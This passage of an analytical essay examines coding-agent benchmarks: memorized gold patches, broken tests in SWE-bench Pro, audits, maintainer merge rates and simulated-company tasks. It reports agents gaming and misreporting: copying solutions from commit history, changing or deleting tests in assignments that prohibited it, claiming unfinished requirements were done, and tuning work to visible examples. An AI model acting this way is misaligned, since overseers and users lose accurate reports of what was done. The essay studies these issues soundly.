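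All three models recalled details of at least some tasks, but the published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini received only the identification number of a task from Django, a library for building websites. It described the fault, which let usernames end in a line break, and reproduced the corrected pattern for valid usernames. Nothing in the prompt could have told it this.
- GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of the issue's title. It reproduced the two new lines of the fix, which stop a login if the username or the password is missing.
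- Claude received a description of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the right file and quoted a comment and four lines of code. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the project before the fix. The answer shows that Claude had memorized some of Astropy's old code, which an agent working on the task can read anyway.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact gold patch, but the model reproduced the patch's two lines from memory and put them in the wrong place. Some websites pass the username under another name, such as `email`. The gold patch reads that value before checking whether the username is missing. GPT-5.2's version checks first, so it would reject every such login. GPT-5.2 had labeled its answer approximate.

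A model may be able to recall a fix without needing to. Gemini's example is a small correction to a single pattern, which a strong model could probably find from the issue alone. Memory matters most when the tests require something that a model cannot work out by reasoning. In another Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1, and identified the code as being from just before that release. It then added the parameter.

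This was one of 31 tasks GPT-5.2 solved that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is only 30 tasks, so gains of this kind could be as large as half a year of apparent progress. OpenAI does not report how many of the 31 solutions depended on memory, or how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. It also says that models do better on problems they have seen, but gives no figures. Its conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure during training is plausible, but the published evidence is too limited to measure the effect.

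LiveCodeBench compares a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. That comparison isn't possible here because all the issues date from 2023 or earlier, before the cutoffs of current models.

### Wrong patches that pass

Because the February audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong patches. SWE-ABS, described in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), searched for such tests with an approach similar to EvalPlus's. It added tests for code that the original tests never run, generated plausible but wrong patches, and wrote tests that reject them.

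On the 30 highest-ranked submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted. A submission that scored 75% would fall to 60% if it lost a fifth of its accepted patches. The 20% estimate may be somewhat too high, because generated tests can also check for behavior that the issue never specified. All 30 submissions changed rank, but small changes are enough to reorder submissions with similar scores.

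### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed to be harder and less exposed to contamination.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 1,865 |
| Projects | 12, all public | 41, of which 18 are private |
| Languages | Python | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript |
| Size of the gold patch | One or two lines in 161 tasks | 107 lines in 4 files on average |
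| Description | The original issue | A rewritten issue with added requirements |

The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks, and published scores are usually for this part. Another 276 tasks come from startups' private code. Scale AI withholds the remaining 858 tasks to check for overfitting. These resemble the public tasks but come from other projects.

Deng and colleagues used only projects with copyleft licenses for the public and held-out parts. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such projects because these licenses generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. The licenses are a legal deterrent, but public code can still end up in a training set. OpenAI's probe found contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, although it was rarer and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting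 AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged signs of memorization on SWE-bench Pro in footnotes to their announcements.

The added requirements are meant to prevent unfair rejections like the one in the pylint task. One task asks for Google Books as a backup source for Open Library, a catalog of books. The requirements name the function to write, the file it belongs in and when the program should use it. When the models were given only the rewritten issue, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. Some of the drop may also occur because the task is harder without the requirements, which tell a model where to make its changes. A high score is better evidence that a model can carry out detailed instructions in a large project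 than that it can trace a vague complaint to its cause.

### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The low starting point exaggerates the rise. The 23.3% came from GPT-5 at medium effort, in runs that Deng and colleagues limited to 50 turns and a cost of $2. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in the paper's main results. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* includes both such limited runs and runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. Looser limits probably explain much of the gap between GPT-5's two high-effort scores, so about 42% is a fairer baseline for later results.

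Under the limits, GPT-5 never submitted a patch in 394 of its 541 failed runs. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 itself classify the causes, and it attributed 380 of these runs to incorrect use of tools, such as those for reading and editing files. A run that ends without a patch is weak evidence about whether the model understood the code.

The tasks from private code help test whether models rely on code they memorized in training. Under what appear to be similar limits, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on these tasks and 22.7% on the public ones, while GPT-5 scored 15.7% and 25.9%. Scale Labs regards the private scores as a more realistic measure of how well models generalize, but the startups' projects may just be harder. The 858 held-out tasks would give a cleaner comparison because they come from public copyleft projects, as the public tasks do. Scale Labs does not plan to publish those results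 on its leaderboards.

### The audit of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, running tests and reading nearby code, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgments 249 (34.1%) were broken. OpenAI reported that about 30% of tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

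The flaws were mostly overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that checked too little of the requested change. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description from Open Library, where the instructions specified one space but the hidden test expected two.

A model can score 80.3% on a benchmark even if 30% of its tasks are broken, since patches can still pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means that the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. Only about 512 tasks are not broken, so the model must have passed at least about 75 broken ones.

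| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| All other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main flaw was weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passed tasks with some other main flaw, at least | 26 | 36 |

Tests that check too little can let an incomplete patch pass, which explains part of this but not all of it. Even if the model passed every task with such tests, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with a different main flaw, or 36 by the engineers' count.

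A strict test still accepts some correct patches, so a model can pass if its patch happens to use the expected name, perhaps because the model followed the project's conventions. A model may also remember the real code. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied the solution from a project's commit history, the record of past changes stored with its code. The firm removed SWE-bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents for this reason in June 2026, before OpenAI's audit.

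We therefore cannot use the 80.3% to estimate how many tasks the model properly solved. Rejecting correct patches may have lowered the score, while accepting incomplete, memorized or copied ones may have raised it. Two models with the same score could also have reached it in different ways.

### Other audits

Several groups besides OpenAI have found faults in SWE-bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a cleaned version, gathered 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 200 tasks and, after repairs and removals, kept 642. In one of its examples, under the instructions, a program should fall back on the name of an application's folder, `Sample.app`. The test accepts only `Sample`, because the gold patch removes the ending, a step the instructions don't mention. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used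 a language model to rate each task's tests from 0 to 100, partly on whether they avoid depending on a particular implementation, and kept only the 461 tasks that scored at least 80.

These results roughly support OpenAI's estimate, but they are weaker as independent confirmation because the audits relied heavily on language models that may make the same mistakes. The two audits each flagged 200 tasks, but not necessarily the same ones. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* cites Task Verification Bench, a study that tested such auditors on defects the benchmarks' maintainers had acknowledged. Counting a defect as found whenever an auditor flagged the task overstated the auditors' success by up to 54 percentage points, because auditors often flag a faulty task for the wrong reason.

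Datacurve instead measured errors in the grading of individual patches. It drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten setups three times on each, and had a language model judge the patches. VentureBeat reported that, by this measure, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At that rejection rate, even a programmer who solved every task would score only 76%, below the 80.3% that a model reached. However, thirty tasks are too few for a precise rate, and the tests will reject fewer correct patches from a model that has learned what they require. Datacurve was also promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%.

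Scale AI has removed some tests from SWE-Bench Pro. According to the project's GitHub page, some were outdated, including tests that required the year to be 2025, and others had been included by mistake. The benchmark's description on Scale Labs' leaderboard does not address OpenAI's February audit. The original SWE-bench team helped OpenAI produce the Verified version in 2024. The news list on the team's website contains no reply to the audit, but it announces newer benchmarks, including ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch.

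### OpenAI's stake in the results

OpenAI audits benchmarks that are used to rank its models, and blaming the tests for failures makes those models look better. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that the July audit came out in the same week as OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the earlier model GPT-5.5, had also scored much lower on SWE-bench Pro than on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's ranking, with 31 points compared with 64 to 84. When DeepSWE replaced SWE-bench Pro in the ranking, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of one version of Anthropic's Claude Code but still just behind another.

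On the other hand, OpenAI published an example of its own GPT-5.2 benefiting from memory, and Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. The other audits also make it unlikely that OpenAI invented the problem. But outsiders cannot check whether it judged borderline tasks fairly because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either 2026 audit. In 2024, it had released the developers' ratings for every task they reviewed.

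The accuracy of these scores matters for safety because OpenAI uses coding benchmarks in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing whether a model's abilities could cause severe harm. In 2024 SWE-bench was one of its tests of whether a model could act autonomously at a "medium" level of risk. Tests that reject correct patches make a model seem less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. For a company deciding whether to release a model, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, though a customer choosing a coding assistant would worry more about a score that is too high.

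### Private tasks and audit trails

As a remedy, OpenAI proposes that experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing models and keep them private where possible. DeepSWE follows the first part of this advice. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 113 original tasks in 91 active projects, and nobody has added the solutions to those projects, so a model cannot find them there. People wrote each task's grading program to check what the software does, however it is implemented. The agents have no internet access.

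Tasks written from scratch can still be flawed. *TestJack* (2026) classified the instructions of 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, or 25.7%, as incomplete. That is close to the share of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but the flaw is milder because *TestJack* looked at requirements that the instructions leave out and that most of the successful models skipped, so the official tests had accepted patches without them. For example, one task's instructions allow two readings of a setting for automatic scrolling, and the tests check only a case where both give the same result. *SWEPatchTest*, which rated the tests, kept 110 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks but only 63% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

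Real-SWE, released in September 2026, uses private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the best system, Claude Code with Fable 5.1, completed 38.8% of its attempts. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and each system tried every task eight times. The repeated attempts show how consistent a system is on those ten tasks but reveal little about how it would do on others. Outsiders also cannot inspect the code or the tests.

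Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" to deal with this last problem. Anyone who publishes a score would also have to report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated names or behavior its tests require, and what checks were made for leaked solutions. They would give a separate score for any cleaner subset of the tasks. The rule would cover companies' internal benchmarks too, such as Expert-SWE, on which OpenAI reported 73.1% when it released GPT-5.5, without describing the tasks or how it had checked them.

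A second score that counts only the sound tasks would be especially useful for SWE-bench Pro. If a model passed 80% of all tasks and 95% of the sound ones, most of its failures would be on flawed tasks. If it passed 80% of both, it would have real weaknesses, and its passes on flawed tasks might be undeserved. OpenAI could have calculated this score from its own labels, and so could anyone else if OpenAI had published them.

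An audit trail is harder to provide for private tasks, because publishing the tests or solutions would let future models be trained on them. A company could instead let an outside reviewer inspect the tasks and publish only the number and type of flaws. Neither approach would show whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch that passes the tests.

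## Passing tests compared with finishing real work

A project's maintainers decide which changes go into its code. They want a patch to solve the problem, be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave the rest of the software working. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how often patches that pass SWE-bench's tests would meet that standard. In other studies from 2026, agents received requests like those people really write, or worked in simulated companies where they first had to find out what to build.

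### Would the maintainers merge the patch?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

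The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They would have merged only 68% of the 47 original human fixes they reviewed, although the projects had accepted all of them. Taste explains part of this, since they rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to an acceptable patch. METR therefore divides the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that the human fixes score 100%.

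The merge rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that about 58% of all attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even allowing for their strictness, though these averages imply slightly over two fifths.

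The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches, so the 68% could be off by about 13 points either way. A true figure of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and 81% would widen it to about 30. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes, which would make the gap look too large. Other choices favored the models. METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although real projects normally require tests.

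The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not resolve the issue. According to The Decoder, many rejections were for functional errors, not style. The distinction matters because a programmer who understands a project can still write untidy code, but a patch that passes the tests without fixing the fault is a false positive.

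The mix of reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

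The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, served as a check for unfair tests. Only one of these tasks had tests that rejected a patch a maintainer would merge. OpenAI had found overly narrow tests in many more tasks a month earlier. The two results are compatible because a narrow test affects the result only when a model writes a correct patch that differs from the expected one, and most of the failed patches were probably wrong.

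METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their patches after maintainers comment on them. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. All five models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

In an earlier randomized trial, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used the AI tools of early 2025. The best models of that time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and meeting maintainers' standards makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since a developer has to find and fix whatever the tests would have missed. The tools in the trial are now nearly two years old, so it does not show how much current agents speed developers up.

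### Requests as people write them

A SWE-bench task starts from an issue that someone wrote for other developers to read. In Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, published in August, the researchers compared such issues with what people type to a coding agent. They took 718 opening requests from a public collection of developers' sessions and had GPT-5.4 sort the information in each one. In 88% of the requests there was little beyond a statement of the problem, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." The same was true of only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. (Real-SWE, the ten-task benchmark from Specific Labs, is unrelated.)

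Kim and colleagues then shortened and reworded 381 tasks from the two benchmarks to match the real requests, without changing the code to repair or the reference solution. They ran seven models three times on each version. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the change in percentage points in the last two columns.

| Model | Original | Realistic | Change, bug fixes | Change, new features |
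|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average, and MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second.

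To find the cause, the researchers removed one kind of information at a time for four of the models. Casual wording alone had no consistent effect. For bug fixes, removing the steps to reproduce the fault, the details of the user's system and other extras lowered scores by 1.8 points. Removing the description of what the software should have done lowered them by another 8.0. For new features, leaving out the reason for the request lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear for only one model.

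A user who writes that a function crashes on an empty list has not said whether it should return zero or report an error. The hidden tests accept only the behavior the developers chose, so a model may understand the function completely and still pick the wrong one. The code was the same in both versions, so most of the fall in these scores reflects missing information about what the user wanted.

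The size of the fall may not carry over to other conditions. The models could not ask questions, although they could in a real session, and none of them was among the strongest of 2026. The researchers also had to choose tasks whose original descriptions contained every kind of information. These descriptions had more information to remove than most, so the fall across the two benchmarks as a whole would probably be smaller than 6.4 points.

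Real sessions also involve more than one request. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 agent sessions in JetBrains programming tools. In a third of them the user sent at least three messages, and these users moved between planning, asking about the code, reviewing it and changing it. Splitting 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into several steps roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently change how many the agent solved. A longer conversation evidently does not help much if it adds no information about the goal.

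### A simulated software company

Agents in a company often have to get that information from other people. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark from November in which an agent joins a simulated engineering organization with 26 colleagues. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real repository. The agent starts with a short handoff note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, resolve contradictions between them, and write the code.

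*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for the German site KIberblick, reports that an agent has eight hours and that the requirements for an assignment are spread over six colleagues on average. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, whereas the human fixes in METR's study changed about 17 lines on average. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

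| Agent's model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given all requirements at the start | about 79% | 8 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment.

### How much of the gap comes from strict grading?

All-or-nothing grading produces a large gap even when an agent does most of the work well. If an assignment has five independent parts and the agent has a 63% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all five right is 0.63⁵, or 9.9%. With six parts, it is 6.3%. We would therefore expect a completion rate of about 7 or 8% for work with five or six such parts, even if the agent had no special weakness at finishing work.

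Stripe, a payments company, published a similar pair of figures in November for agents that connect software to its payment system. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. The same calculation with five parts turns 78.1% into 29.1%. The match is partly luck, because the choice of five was arbitrary, but it shows that such a gap is ordinary.

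The calculation does not explain the last row of the SWE-CoWork table. With a 79% pass rate for each part, GPT-6 Astra should have completed between 24 and 31 of the 101 assignments, but it still completed eight. In a sample of this size, chance could hide a small improvement but is unlikely to hide a tripling. The additional passes must have been mostly in assignments where something else was still wrong.

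Most assignments may contain at least one part that is too hard for current agents, however clear the explanation. Alternatively, some tests may check for things that even the full requirements leave out, as many in SWE-bench Pro did, so agents could complete those assignments only by luck. Measuring how often skilled programmers complete the assignments under the same rules would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

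How much a failed test matters also depends on the software. In a billing system it may mean customers pay the wrong amount, while in another program the fault may take five minutes to correct. Scoring by the share of tests passed counts both as a small loss, and scoring by the share of assignments completed counts both as total failure.

### Not knowing what to build, and not building it

In the experiment with full requirements, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell by 16 points from about 37%, so missing information accounts for roughly two fifths of its original failures. The analysis of Claude Opus 5.5's runs gives nearly the same split. Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% failed even though the agent knew the requirement.

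The missing information had little to do with understanding code. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages and learned roughly 2% of what its colleagues knew.

The other failures are harder to interpret. An agent that knows a requirement and still fails its test may have misread the code, but it may also have forgotten the requirement or stopped too early. Opus 5.5 ended 49 runs with work still open, and 255 of the 826 requirements it reported as finished failed their tests. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also reports unsupported claims of completion, in 25 tasks where coding agents build or improve other agents. Those agents also tuned their work to the few visible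 examples, which can let them pass known cases without doing what was asked.

Agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 SWE-CoWork assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests. The agents didn't follow the instruction in these cases, but they may have understood both it and the code.

These figures depend heavily on language models, as Cornelißen points out. GPT-5.6 Terra played the colleagues, and GPT-6 Astra classified the agents' behavior. Real colleagues might volunteer more information than the simulated ones, or take longer to answer.

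Tasks that span several repositories are a better test of whether an agent sees how pieces of code depend on each other. If a developer renames a field in the data that a server sends, for example, every app that reads the field has to change too. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) tested five models on 171 such tasks in November. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.5%, and the most common failure, at 44.2%, was changes that did not fit together. On the 120 tasks of *WideSWE* (2026), the best of seven setups solved 42.5%. Some agents overlooked a repository or file that needed changing, which suggests that they had not understood the dependencies. Others recognized that work was necessary but left it undone.

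### Two models with the same index score

Benchmark scores can also fail to predict which of two models does better work. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and separately tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% on these tasks. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166.

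By November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, according to Hong's 2026 follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested reached the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings.

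Models that tie on the index can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall because of a record score in mathematics, but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. The 17-point difference comes from one organization's tasks, few of which are mainly about programming. It is good evidence that an overall index can miss large differences in useful work, but weak evidence about how well either model understands code.

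### What agents do finish

Some models can solve most tasks even under strict grading. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), released in December, simulates 56 nine-hour workdays in companies with 15 colleagues and nine business systems. The agent has routine duties and a larger project, and new events keep changing its priorities. It solves a workday only if it completes everything required and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than a fifth.

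ORGWorld shows that the best current agent, Fable 5.2, can often keep track of many obligations for a whole simulated day, ask colleagues for what it needs and finish. The weaknesses that SWE-CoWork found in Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra may therefore not apply to every model. However, ORGWorld is mostly office work, so it does not show that Fable 5.2 would do equally well in SWE-CoWork.

The eight SWE-CoWork assignments that GPT-6 Astra finished are evidence of considerable ability. If they were close to the average size, each would have taken a programmer days, and the agent had eight hours. Even when it did not finish an assignment, it usually wrote a large amount of working code in a project it had not worked on before.

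In November, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) measured such partial success more carefully. Practicing engineers wrote 100 change requests, with a median length of 148 words, for large open-source projects. The median reference solution changes 471 lines. The grading gives partial credit but sets conditions that a patch must meet, based on what a maintainer would refuse to merge. For nearly half the tasks, the engineers also tested the grading on alternative solutions and on deliberately lazy or deceptive ones.

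Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 was third with 46.5%. These scores are high for tasks that Pigott selected because the strongest models found them difficult. Together with the contest victories, they make it implausible that current models only match words or repeat old answers. But the models were much less reliable than the averages suggest. Each tried every task about five times, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit on every attempt.
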